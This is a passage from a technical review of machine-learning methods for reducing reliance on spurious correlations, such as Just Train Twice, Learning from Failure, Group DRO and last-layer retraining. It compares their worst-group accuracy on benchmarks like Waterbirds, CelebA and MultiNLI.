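Later papers usually build on the comparison by Liu and colleagues. They started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on validation data with attribute labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO also uses attribute labels for the whole training set, so it serves as a reference for the accuracy the other methods could be expected to reach at best.

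| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

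*Just Train Twice* beats standard training by 16.2 percentage points on average and closes 75% of the gap to Group DRO. The share ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues gave it four coarse groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. They also left out an adjustment for small groups that they used for the other three Group DRO results. They caution that label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset. *Just Train Twice* therefore probably owes most of its gain to repeating toxic comments.

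*Just Train Twice* lowers average accuracy by 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.8 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments. Some loss is expected when a classifier stops using a cue that usually works, but on CelebA Group DRO loses only 2.7 points and has higher worst-group accuracy. Most of the loss on CelebA therefore comes from the imperfect weights or the training settings.

The size of the drop in average accuracy also depends on how the groups are averaged. On Waterbirds, standard training is right on 99.3% of the landbirds on land, 96.3% of the waterbirds on water, 73.3% of the landbirds on water and 72.6% of the waterbirds on land. Weighting these figures by the groups' shares of the training data gives the 97.3% in the table, while a plain mean gives 85.4%. Papers sometimes mix the two averages. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina,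 Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 84.1% for standard training next to the 93.3% that Liu and colleagues reported for *Just Train Twice*. Reweighting then seems to raise average accuracy by nine points, although Liu and colleagues found that it lowered it by four.

### Faces and actions

Nam and colleagues had tested *Learning from Failure* on CelebA a year earlier, using two labels. Gender was the spurious attribute for both.

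| Label | Method | Unbiased accuracy | Accuracy on bias-conflicting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Standard training | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| Blond hair | *Learning from Failure* | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| Blond hair | Group DRO | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| Heavy makeup | Standard training | 62.0% | 33.8% |
| Heavy makeup | *Learning from Failure* | 66.2% | 45.5% |
| Heavy makeup | Group DRO | 64.9% | 50.2% |

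For hair colour, the method nearly matches Group DRO without using attribute labels, and accuracy on the bias-aligned groups falls only from 88.0% to 87.2%. For makeup, unbiased accuracy rises by only four points, and the main classifier still misclassifies more than half of the bias-conflicting faces. Both tasks use the same photographs and spurious attribute, so success with one label does not reliably predict success with another.

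These figures differ from those of Liu and colleagues partly because they are averages over groups, not accuracies on the worst group. But even when averaged over the four groups, the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' standard classifier is 82.7%, far above the 70.3% that Nam and colleagues found for theirs and close to what they found for *Learning from Failure*.

The rest probably comes from training and tuning. Liu and colleagues used a larger network and chose the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs and kept *q* at 0.7. If their standard classifier was as accurate on non-blond women as Liu and colleagues' was (95.1%), it was right on only about 10% of the blond men. Better-tuned standard training may therefore achieve part of the improvement that Nam and colleagues measured. They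 tested on CelebA's official validation set, which has only 182 blond men among 19,867 faces, and those 182 pictures determine a quarter of the unbiased accuracy.

Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, *Biased Action Recognition* (BAR), because they found existing tests unrealistic. It contains 2,595 photographs of six actions, each with a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on a water surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. Crowd workers checked whether each photograph showed the action and its typical place. The 1,941 photographs that showed both became the training set, and the 654 that showed the action in another place became the test set.

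Accuracy on this test set rose from 51.9% with standard training to 63.0% with *Learning from Failure*. ReBias, another method that needs no attribute labels, reached 59.7%. *Learning from Failure* raised accuracy on climbing from 59.1% to 79.4%, but on throwing only from 28.6% to 33.7%. The results for standard training were unstable, with a standard deviation of 17 points for climbing across three runs.

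It is unclear why the method works on BAR, because the training set should contain almost no bias-conflicting samples to upweight. The sorting was meant to remove every photograph with an untypical place. Nam and colleagues suggest that the method makes the network concentrate on relatively hard samples. Perhaps photographs in which the typical place is less prominent get larger weights, but checking this would require finer labels. Like Waterbirds, BAR is only partly a natural test, since the researchers made the correlation nearly perfect by selecting the images.

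### Corrupted inputs compared with the true attribute

Puli and colleagues tested how close their auxiliary classifiers with corrupted inputs come to ones that receive the true attribute. They ran the weighting method NURD on Waterbirds and on chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts. The X-rays come from two collections, MIMIC and CheXpert, and the spurious attribute is the hospital, which affects the images through differences such as the type of scanner. They set the strength of the correlation between hospital and heart condition themselves, taking 90% of the enlarged hearts from MIMIC and 90% of the normal ones from CheXpert. They dropped pneumonia, the original task, because even a method given the hospital performed poorly on it.

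The table's NURD columns give accuracy on test sets where the correlation is reversed. The last column gives worst-group accuracy for *Just Train Twice* on the usual version of Waterbirds.

| Input of the auxiliary classifier | Waterbirds, NURD | X-rays, NURD | Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attribute | 87.2% | 81.7% | – |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Masked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
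| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% | 75.0% |
| Added noise | 82.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Intact image | – | – | 86.5% |
| None (standard training) | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

On Waterbirds, three of the corruptions do practically as well as the true background labels. On the X-rays, masking the centre works best and achieves 82% of the improvement that the hospital labels give. The corruption may remove some of the differences between hospitals, or some may be mixed up with signs of the heart itself.

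Random crops and added noise served as controls, since neither is designed to remove the content. With *Just Train Twice*, they eliminate nearly all the gain over standard training, and random crops make the X-ray classifier worse than it is with standard training. The benefit therefore depends on what the auxiliary classifier learns, not on reweighting alone. The improvement over plain *Just Train Twice* is modest, between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and Puli and colleagues do not report the spread for these runs.

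The same pattern appeared in text. On MultiNLI, with negation as the spurious attribute, *Just Train Twice* had a worst-group accuracy of 71.3% when the auxiliary classifier saw intact sentences, 72.1% when it did not see the first sentence, and 74.3% when it saw the words in random order. Standard training reached 67.9%.

On HANS, which Utama and colleagues also used, Puli and colleagues tested a method that weights samples by a power of 1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*. It scored 69.3% when the biased classifier was given handcrafted features for word overlap, 68.4% when it was given shuffled runs of three words, and 65.2% when the first sentence was hidden from it. Standard training scored 63.6%. The small gain from hiding the first sentence is expected because doing so also hides the overlap.

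### Weighting by confidence alone

A study from April 2026 returns to the auxiliary classifier that sees only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. Despite the title, the method does not multiply the two classifiers' outputs. It gives each sample the weight

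$$w=\frac{1}{\bigl(\max_c p_b(c)\bigr)^{\lambda}+\epsilon},\qquad \lambda=1.5,$$

where *p<sub>b</sub>*(*c*) is the probability that the hypothesis-only classifier gives to label *c*, and ε is a small constant. The weights are then rescaled to an average of 1.

Unlike the earlier formulas, this one uses the highest probability for any label, not the probability of the recorded label. Suppose the classifier assigns a 90% probability to contradiction when the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping". A pair with this hypothesis gets the same small weight whether it is a contradiction or one of the rare exceptions. Because the weight depends only on the hypothesis, the proportions of the three labels stay the same among pairs that share a hypothesis. The method makes sentences with strong cues count less, but it does not remove the correlation between cue and label.

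The measured effect is small. Test accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the main classifier's agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. On 150 test pairs with a negation word and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

The paper also contradicts itself. The hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy is 57.7% in the text but 45.8% in the results table. The higher figure cannot be right if all the figures come from the same test set. The main classifier is right 89.1% of the time, so both classifiers would have to be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, but their reported agreement is only 45.0%. The weights listed for example sentences differ by a factor of ten, while the formula gives a factor of less than four for the same confidences. According to the abstract, an experiment found the best λ, but the caption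 of the corresponding graph describes that experiment as simulated. These results are weak evidence for reweighting, and the formula would be a poor choice even if the numbers were reliable.

### One named attribute per test

Each of these tests measures reliance on an attribute that was already known. MultiNLI has at least two such attributes, negation words and word overlap, and Puli and colleagues tested them in separate experiments with different methods and settings. CelebA's 40 annotations allow 1,560 combinations of a label and a spurious attribute, but most papers test only the combination of hair colour and gender.

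High worst-group accuracy doesn't rule out that the main classifier has switched to another spurious attribute, as it did with the two background colours in Multi-Color MNIST. The researchers had added both colours themselves, so they knew to check for each. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, which may be hard in real applications. Four datasets are also a small sample for predicting results on a fifth, especially because researchers have been developing and tuning methods on these same four for years.

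### The best results in 2026

The 2020 and 2021 figures for *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares *Just Train Twice* with newer methods that also use attribute labels only in the validation data. Its results come from Gourabathina and colleagues and from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

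| Method | Source of the weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* (2021) | First classifier's errors | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | First classifier's probabilities | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MARLA (2026) | First classifier's probabilities | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| POTER (2026) | Similarity to reference samples | 90.9% | 90.4% | – | 71.0% |

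The leading methods are now too close to rank on Waterbirds. Gourabathina and colleagues quote 91.0% for the method in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), and Fazla and Hashemi reached 91.9% with their selected tenth of the data. These methods are about as good as Group DRO with the true groups. The methods still differ on CelebA, where POTER, which has no auxiliary classifier, is more than five points ahead of MARLA.

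Methods that learn from a first classifier's errors are still competitive. One example is MARLA, by Gourabathina and colleagues, which trains a standard classifier on 80% of the training data and weights the remaining samples in proportion to *e*<sup>γ(1 − *p<sub>b</sub>*)</sup>. No sample can then count more than *e*<sup>γ</sup> times as much as another, which avoids the extreme weights of the inverse probability. MARLA then finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which the heavily weighted samples vary most. It learns a small correction to the first classifier's scores along those directions instead of training a second network.

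Newer measurements of *Just Train Twice* are mixed. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists it at 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for standard training. These figures confirm the large gains on images.

The gain on MultiNLI does not hold up in *UNMASK*, where *Just Train Twice* has a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% with BERT, compared with 62.1% for standard training. The worst group in that test has only 87 sentence pairs, so over three runs the difference is one more correct answer out of 261. With RoBERTa, a stronger language model, *Just Train Twice* gets three fewer right than standard training. The best method in *UNMASK*, SCER, reaches 73.9% with BERT and 77.0% with RoBERTa, both below the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with Group DRO and BERT in 2019.

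## Comparisons with other ways to reduce reliance on a spurious attribute

Some methods combine the auxiliary classifier's output with the main classifier's predictions during training, or use it to change the main classifier's training targets, rather than to weight samples. Others work with groups, clusters or artificial images, or repair a network after training. Most published comparisons change several of these things at once, so the few that change only one are the most informative.

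### Three uses of one auxiliary classifier

In the cleanest test of this kind, Utama and colleagues compared reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation. They gave all three methods probabilities from the same kind of auxiliary classifier, a copy of BERT trained on a small subset of the data.

A product of experts, as used by He and colleagues, applies the training loss to the two classifiers' combined prediction. If word overlap alone makes "entailment" very likely, the combined prediction is already good, so the loss does little to make the main classifier learn from the overlap.

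Confidence regularisation changes the targets. A third network, the teacher, first goes through standard training. The main classifier then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities *p<sub>t</sub>* in a flattened form:

$$\tilde p_t(j)=\frac{p_t(j)^{\,1-p_b}}{\sum_k p_t(k)^{\,1-p_b}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The target for the recorded label falls to 0.40 if *p<sub>b</sub>* is 0.9, but only to 0.87 if *p<sub>b</sub>* is 0.1. Every sample keeps its full weight and its most probable label, but the main classifier learns to be less confident on samples whose recorded label the auxiliary classifier can predict.

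The table shows averages over five runs. The last two columns show results on PAWS for models trained on the Quora question pairs. PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The PAWS figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for one of the two labels.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates |
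|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5% | 61.5% | 85.6% | 63.1% | 17.6 | 48.7 |
| Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 69.9 | 43.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% | 87.9% | 66.1% | 33.1 | 49.2 |

Reweighting and the product of experts score within half a point of each other on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS. This fits Xiong and colleagues' derivation that the product of experts has the same optimum as inverse-probability weights. In practice, the product of experts has the advantage of limiting each sample's influence, because the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to its label's score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. A single sample with a tiny *p<sub>b</sub>* therefore cannot dominate training as it can with uncapped inverse weights.

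Confidence regularisation lowers accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.1 for reweighting and 3.8 for the product of experts. It also does slightly better on both FEVER test sets. On the PAWS non-duplicates, however, its gain is less than a third as large. Flattened targets leave the correlation between word overlap and label in place, so the main classifier can still use the overlap, but with less confidence. The method is therefore a reasonable choice when accuracy on ordinary data matters most, but a poor one when the correlation could reverse.

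The large gains on PAWS also need to be read with caution, because both methods seem to have made the main classifier less likely to predict "duplicate", which by itself raises the score on non-duplicates. On ordinary Quora data, the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7 with reweighting and to 77.4 with the product of experts. Annealing the weights lowered the reweighted classifier's score on the PAWS non-duplicates from 69.9 to 61.8 and only partly restored its score on ordinary duplicates.

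Utama and colleagues also compared their auxiliary classifier with ones built for a known attribute. For reweighting, the known-attribute version reached 69.2% on HANS and 51.2 on the PAWS non-duplicates, so targeting word overlap brought no clear advantage. It also risked lowering accuracy on other datasets. They trained MultiNLI models with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other inference datasets. The version aimed at word overlap lost accuracy on two of them and gained 0.4 points on average, while the version with the subset-trained classifier gained on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

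This is probably because the subset-trained classifier picks up more than one cue. Across ten random subsets, nearly all such classifiers were right on 79–85% of the pairs that word overlap predicts correctly and on 56–59% of the rest. For cues in the second sentence, the corresponding ranges were 72–77% and 48–50%.

### Correcting the scores with group frequencies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, add a correction to the main classifier's scores during training. If *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the score for label *j* and *a<sub>x</sub>* is the attribute value in the picture, the loss is

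$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)+\ln \hat P(y,a_x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+\ln \hat P(j,a_x)}},$$

where $\hat P(j,a)$ is the estimated share of the training data in the group with label *j* and attribute *a*. For a picture with water, the correction already favours "waterbird", so the main classifier does not need to learn that preference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best classifier under this loss also has the highest possible unbiased accuracy, provided that the picture determines the attribute.

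The correction is closely related to the product of experts. Since *P*(*j*, *a*) = *P*(*a*) *P*(*j* | *a*) and *P*(*a*) is the same for every label, *P*(*a*) cancels in the fraction, leaving *P*(*j* | *a*). An ideal auxiliary classifier would output this same probability, so the two methods would then have identical losses.

They differ when the auxiliary classifier is overconfident. The product of experts uses its probabilities for each sample directly. Logit correction uses them only to decide which attribute value a picture has, and then counts how often that value occurs with each label:

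1. Train the auxiliary classifier with the generalized cross-entropy loss, alongside the main one.
2. Treat its probability for label *j* as the probability that the picture has the attribute value that usually goes with *j*.
3. Average these probabilities over the samples with each recorded label, using a moving average over batches, to estimate the group shares.

In the dataset of 1,000 birds, suppose the auxiliary classifier gives a probability of 0.999 to the label suggested by the background. The product of experts would then divide out odds of 999 to 1. Logit correction would estimate shares of about 0.475 for waterbirds on water and 0.025 for landbirds on water, which gives the correct odds of about 19 to 1. However, logit correction needs an additional assumption about how labels and attribute values pair up, which in the basic version is that each label goes with one attribute value.

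For their main comparison, Liu, Zhang and colleagues used bFFHQ, a set of face photographs labeled "young" or "old" in which 99.5% of the training images show young women or old men. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images was about 57% with standard training, 62.2% with *Learning from Failure*, and 66.5% when they replaced the weights in *Learning from Failure* with the logit correction and kept the rest of the pipeline. This is good evidence against the *Learning from Failure* weighting formula, but it does not show that logit correction would beat weights derived from the same estimated group shares.

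Another argument for the correction is that, unlike weights, it forces larger margins for rare groups. In measurements on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, bias-conflicting samples did end up with larger margins than bias-aligned ones. But the correction only requires the margins to differ by a fixed amount, so its effect shrinks as the margins grow, just as the effect of a weight does.

### Selecting the hardest samples again and again

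Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does not need an auxiliary classifier. It is the average loss over the fraction α of the training samples that currently have the highest loss. Formally, the method minimises

$$\max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},$$

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss of sample *i*. The cap on *q<sub>i</sub>* prevents the maximum from concentrating on fewer than α*n* samples. The result bounds the average loss of every possible group that makes up at least a share α of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that group. This protection is also the method's weakness, because most sets of hard samples have nothing to do with the spurious attribute.

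Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies for CVaR of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. *Just Train Twice* scored 5 to 17 points higher across the four datasets. On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, which corresponds to 1,387 images. This is exactly the number of blond men in the training set, but CVaR's selection missed most of them.

Constant re-selection seems to be part of the problem. The table gives the results of the test described earlier, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the error set of *Just Train Twice* at regular intervals, retuning all settings for each interval.

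| Error set replaced | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never | 93.3% | 86.7% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, replacing the error set every 50 epochs worked slightly better than never replacing it, and replacing it every 20 epochs worked worse than every 10. These results do not fully support their conclusion that keeping the set fixed is critical. CVaR should be preferable only when nothing is known about the spurious attribute, including whether it is easy to learn, and the labels are clean enough for high losses to be meaningful.

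### Working with groups instead of samples

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the same idea of a worst case, but restricts it to known groups:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta).$$

During training, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) increases the weight of groups with a high loss and decreases the weight of the others. Fixed group weights correct for differences in size, while group DRO also responds to differences in difficulty, so a large group that is hard to classify can end up with more weight than a small, easy one.

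This flexibility does not consistently improve worst-group accuracy. Asaad and colleagues quote results from a shared benchmark in which every method received the true groups. Group DRO reached 78.6% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA and 70.6% on CivilComments, while fixed weights reached 86.9%, 89.7% and 65.3%. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, about 13 points higher than in the benchmark.

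Such differences are plausible because group DRO depends heavily on regularisation. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) shows that group DRO's worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds becomes unstable after about 100 epochs, while its training accuracy stays close to 100%. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, the largest group loss no longer indicates which group needs more weight. Group DRO should beat reweighting when attribute labels are available for the whole training set and the groups differ in difficulty as well as size.

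Without attribute labels, one can try to infer environments, which are subsets of the training data where the spurious correlation differs in strength. EIIL, which Creager and colleagues developed at the same time as *Just Train Twice*, also starts from the errors of a standard classifier. It uses them to divide the training data, then trains a second classifier that should predict equally well in every part. If the first classifier used only the background, the background would always match the label in one part and never in the other, so only the bird would predict the label in both.

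This avoids choosing a repetition factor, but it relies on the same assumptions about the first classifier's errors as *Just Train Twice*. Yang and colleagues' finding that EIIL groups many minority samples with the majority is therefore equally a concern for both methods.

### Clusters in place of errors

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, look for groups in a network's internal features instead. They noticed that after standard training to recognise blond hair, images of the same gender lay close together, although the network had received no gender labels. They therefore cluster the features within each class and give every sample in cluster *k* the weight

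$$\omega_k=\frac{\text{average loss in cluster }k}{N_k},$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>* is the cluster's size. The total weight of a cluster is then proportional to its average loss. A small cluster that the main classifier handles well gets no special emphasis, so rare but harmless variations do less damage than they would with weights based on size alone.

Seo and colleagues tested 22 CelebA labels rather than hair colour alone, always with gender as the spurious attribute. Average worst-group accuracy across the tasks was 39.9% with standard training, 69.8% with clustering and 69.7% with group DRO, which used the true groups. *Learning from Failure* averaged only 21.9%. It was worse than standard training on 17 tasks, and on a few tasks it misclassified almost every example in one group.

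In the study comparing clustering with reweighting, *Learning from Failure* reaches 34.2% for blond hair, but Liu and colleagues obtained 77.2% after tuning *q* and other settings. The size of the study's gap between clustering and reweighting is therefore unreliable. The match with group DRO is more convincing.

*Let Samples Speak*, published in December 2025, defines its clusters by distance. It computes the average feature vector of each class and flags every sample that lies closer to the average of another class than to its own. A waterbird on land, for instance, may lie closer to the landbirds. The theory behind the method describes a sample by an intended feature of strength 1 and a spurious one of strength *B*, where a share ρ of the samples is bias-aligned. The rule separates the groups if

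$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1.$$

At ρ = 0.95, *B* must exceed 1.05, and at ρ = 0.6 it must exceed 2.24. The paper presents this as an alternative to assuming that spurious attributes are easy to learn. But it still requires the spurious feature to be the stronger one, so it would fail in much the same situations as an auxiliary classifier.

For each class, the method then estimates the average without the correlation by taking the midpoint between the averages of the flagged and unflagged samples. It learns to rescale the features so that samples move towards their class's midpoint, which shrinks the features that carry the background. Finally, it trains a new last layer. On Waterbirds, this layer's worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with balanced sampling alone, 87.9% with rescaled features alone and 91.4% with both. The two clusters matter, since rescaling raised the original 72.6% only to 74.0% when random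 samples replaced them.

The method reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on MultiNLI, beating *Just Train Twice* by 0.5 to 4.4 points. It also reached 79.5% on CivilComments, over nine points higher than every method that was given the true groups. Better clustering alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The method also fits its feature rescaling on validation data, which are already balanced for Waterbirds.

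Clustering a standard classifier's features should have an advantage over error-based weights when the classifier fits nearly all training samples, because few errors remain to base the weights on, while the features may still separate the groups.

### Pairs of images and penalties on dependence

Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) uses a first classifier's predictions to match each image with partners that have the same label but a different prediction, and with counterexamples that have a different label but the same prediction. If the first classifier relies on the background, a waterbird on land gets waterbirds on water as partners and landbirds on land as counterexamples. A contrastive loss then pulls the image's features toward those of its partners and away from those of its counterexamples, which a model can achieve by ignoring the background.

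Pairing samples, as Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) does, uses rare images more fully than repeating them. The 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds training set form about 59,000 different pairs. *Let Samples Speak* reports higher worst-group accuracy for CnC than for *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds (88.5% against 86.7%) and CelebA (88.8% against 81.1%). On CivilComments, CnC's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower (68.9% against 69.3%), and its average accuracy was more than nine points lower. The gain on CelebA makes pairing attractive for images, although CnC still depends on the first classifier's predictions and on some bias-conflicting samples.

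An independence penalty acts directly on the main classifier's features. In the adversarial version, a second network is trained to predict the spurious attribute from those features, and the main classifier is penalised when the second network succeeds. The penalty usually needs attribute labels for the training set, and it conflicts with the task when the data are skewed. If 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, features that identify the bird perfectly also identify the background 95% of the time, so removing all information about the background necessarily makes the birds harder to recognise.

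One can avoid this by measuring the dependence separately within each class or, as in NURD, by applying the penalty to the weighted data. Penalties are therefore most useful when combined with weights, for features such as overall brightness that depend on both the bird and the background.

ReBias needs no attribute labels. It penalises a model for depending on the features of a deliberately limited network, such as one that sees only small patches of an image. This requires knowing what kind of network would pick up the spurious attribute and little else. On Nam and colleagues' dataset of action photographs, ReBias scored a few points lower than *Learning from Failure*.

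### Creating bias-conflicting images

Reweighting can repeat a rare image, but it cannot show the same bird in a new place. Mixing tries to get more variety from the existing images. In the version by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, each image that the auxiliary classifier misclassifies is blended with a correctly classified image of the same class:

$$x'=\lambda x_{\text{conflicting}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{aligned}},\qquad 0.5\le\lambda\le 1.$$

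The mixed image keeps the same label, and the rare image always contributes at least half of it. On bFFHQ, mixing alone raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 56.9% to 63.2%, slightly above *Learning from Failure*. Combined with logit correction, it reached 69.7%. Mixing can thus complement other methods, but it needs bias-conflicting images to start from.

*BiasEdit* can start without any. It first asks a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to list keywords for every training image. For each class *c*, it then considers the keywords that make the class more likely and selects the one with the highest mutual information,

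$$\mathrm{MI}=H(Z_c)-H(Z_c\mid W_a).$$

*Z<sub>c</sub>* indicates whether an image belongs to the class, *W<sub>a</sub>* indicates whether it has the keyword *a*, and *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two equally common classes, a keyword that matches the class 95% of the time provides about 0.71 bits of information. A keyword that occurs in only one of 1,000 images provides about 0.001 bits, so the rule does not select rare keywords. On Waterbirds, it selected "water" and "forest".

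An image-editing model then makes two new versions of every training image, one that changes only the background and one that changes only the bird. The classifier goes through standard training on the original and edited images together.

The table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting and bias-aligned test images when the original training data contained no bias-conflicting samples. SelecMix is another mixing method. In Dogs & Cats, the spurious attribute is fur brightness.

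| Dataset | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | SelecMix | *BiasEdit* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.6% / 100.0% | 1.1% / 100.0% | 2.2% / 99.9% | 91.3% / 96.6% |
| bFFHQ | 38.0% / 99.3% | 39.5% / 97.9% | 39.2% / 92.2% | 62.5% / 98.9% |
| Dogs & Cats | 20.0% / 97.3% | 30.4% / 83.5% | 32.4% / 72.3% | 59.0% / 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7% / 95.1% | 39.9% / 83.5% | 54.7% / 84.2% | 58.3% / 91.5% |

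Editing should beat reweighting in this situation, and it does so by a wide margin. The Waterbirds figures are much lower than those for pretrained networks because these networks were trained from scratch. A random selection of original and edited images, no larger than the original training set, worked almost as well, so the additional data were not the main reason for the gain. The benefit was smaller on web photographs of doctors and nurses, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 53.1% on bias-conflicting images but fell from 92.4% to 88.3% on bias-aligned ones.

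The method relies on the pretrained models and the class names. It removes the class name from the keywords, but otherwise cannot distinguish a spurious attribute from a real one. For the label "old", a keyword such as "wrinkles" could have the highest mutual information, and editing out the wrinkles would remove what the classifier should learn. A person should therefore check the selected keywords, which is far less work than labelling every image.

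In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) generate new images without naming the attribute. They cluster each class by the features of a pretrained image encoder and adapt an image generator to the clusters, learning one code per cluster. They then produce more images for the rare clusters. After standard training on the original and generated images, they retrain the last layer on a generated set with the same number of images for each group of similar clusters.

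Luo and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, without using attribute labels even in the validation data. They also report that 93.7% of the images in a typical Waterbirds cluster share the same background. This figure is not very informative about the clusters, because 95% of the images in each class already share a background.

### Going beyond a balanced mix

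The gradient extrapolation of Asaad and colleagues, described earlier, is equivalent, on average, to training on another mix, so it is also a kind of reweighting. It differs mainly in that it can produce mixes that no positive weights on the flagged and unflagged sets could.

Extrapolation matters when a first classifier flags samples imprecisely. Suppose 40% of the flagged waterbirds are on land and all the unflagged ones are on water. In any mix of the two sets with non-negative weights, at most 40% of the waterbirds are on land. Extrapolation can reach 50% by giving the flagged set a total weight of 1.25 and the unflagged set a weight of −0.25. The negative weight pushes up the loss on the unflagged images, which explains why training becomes unstable when the extrapolation goes too far. On Colored MNIST at 99.5% alignment, Asaad and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 1.22 for the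 factor β when the second batch is halfway to balance. At 1.2, the accuracy already varied strongly during training.

Plain balanced sampling with the true attribute labels is a direct control for extrapolation. Extrapolation improved on it by less than one point at every level of alignment on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. On bFFHQ, extrapolation raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.1%, but that score counts only bias-conflicting test images. A mix that favours these images can raise the score even if accuracy on other images falls. The method's benefit should therefore be greatest when the flagged set contains wrongly flagged samples, or when the rare group matters more than the rest.

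### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Its last layer combines the internal features into a score for each label, and standard training can give the background features too much influence there. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, corrects only this layer:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
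2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on a small set that contains equally many samples from each group.

DFR's small set usually comes from the validation data and needs attribute labels. *Just Train Twice* uses the same labels to tune its settings, so the two methods require roughly the same knowledge. In the comparison in *Let Samples Speak*, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, which was 0.8 to 7.2 points higher than *Just Train Twice*. Someone with labelled validation data can apparently gain more by training the last layer on it than by using it only to choose *T* and λ.

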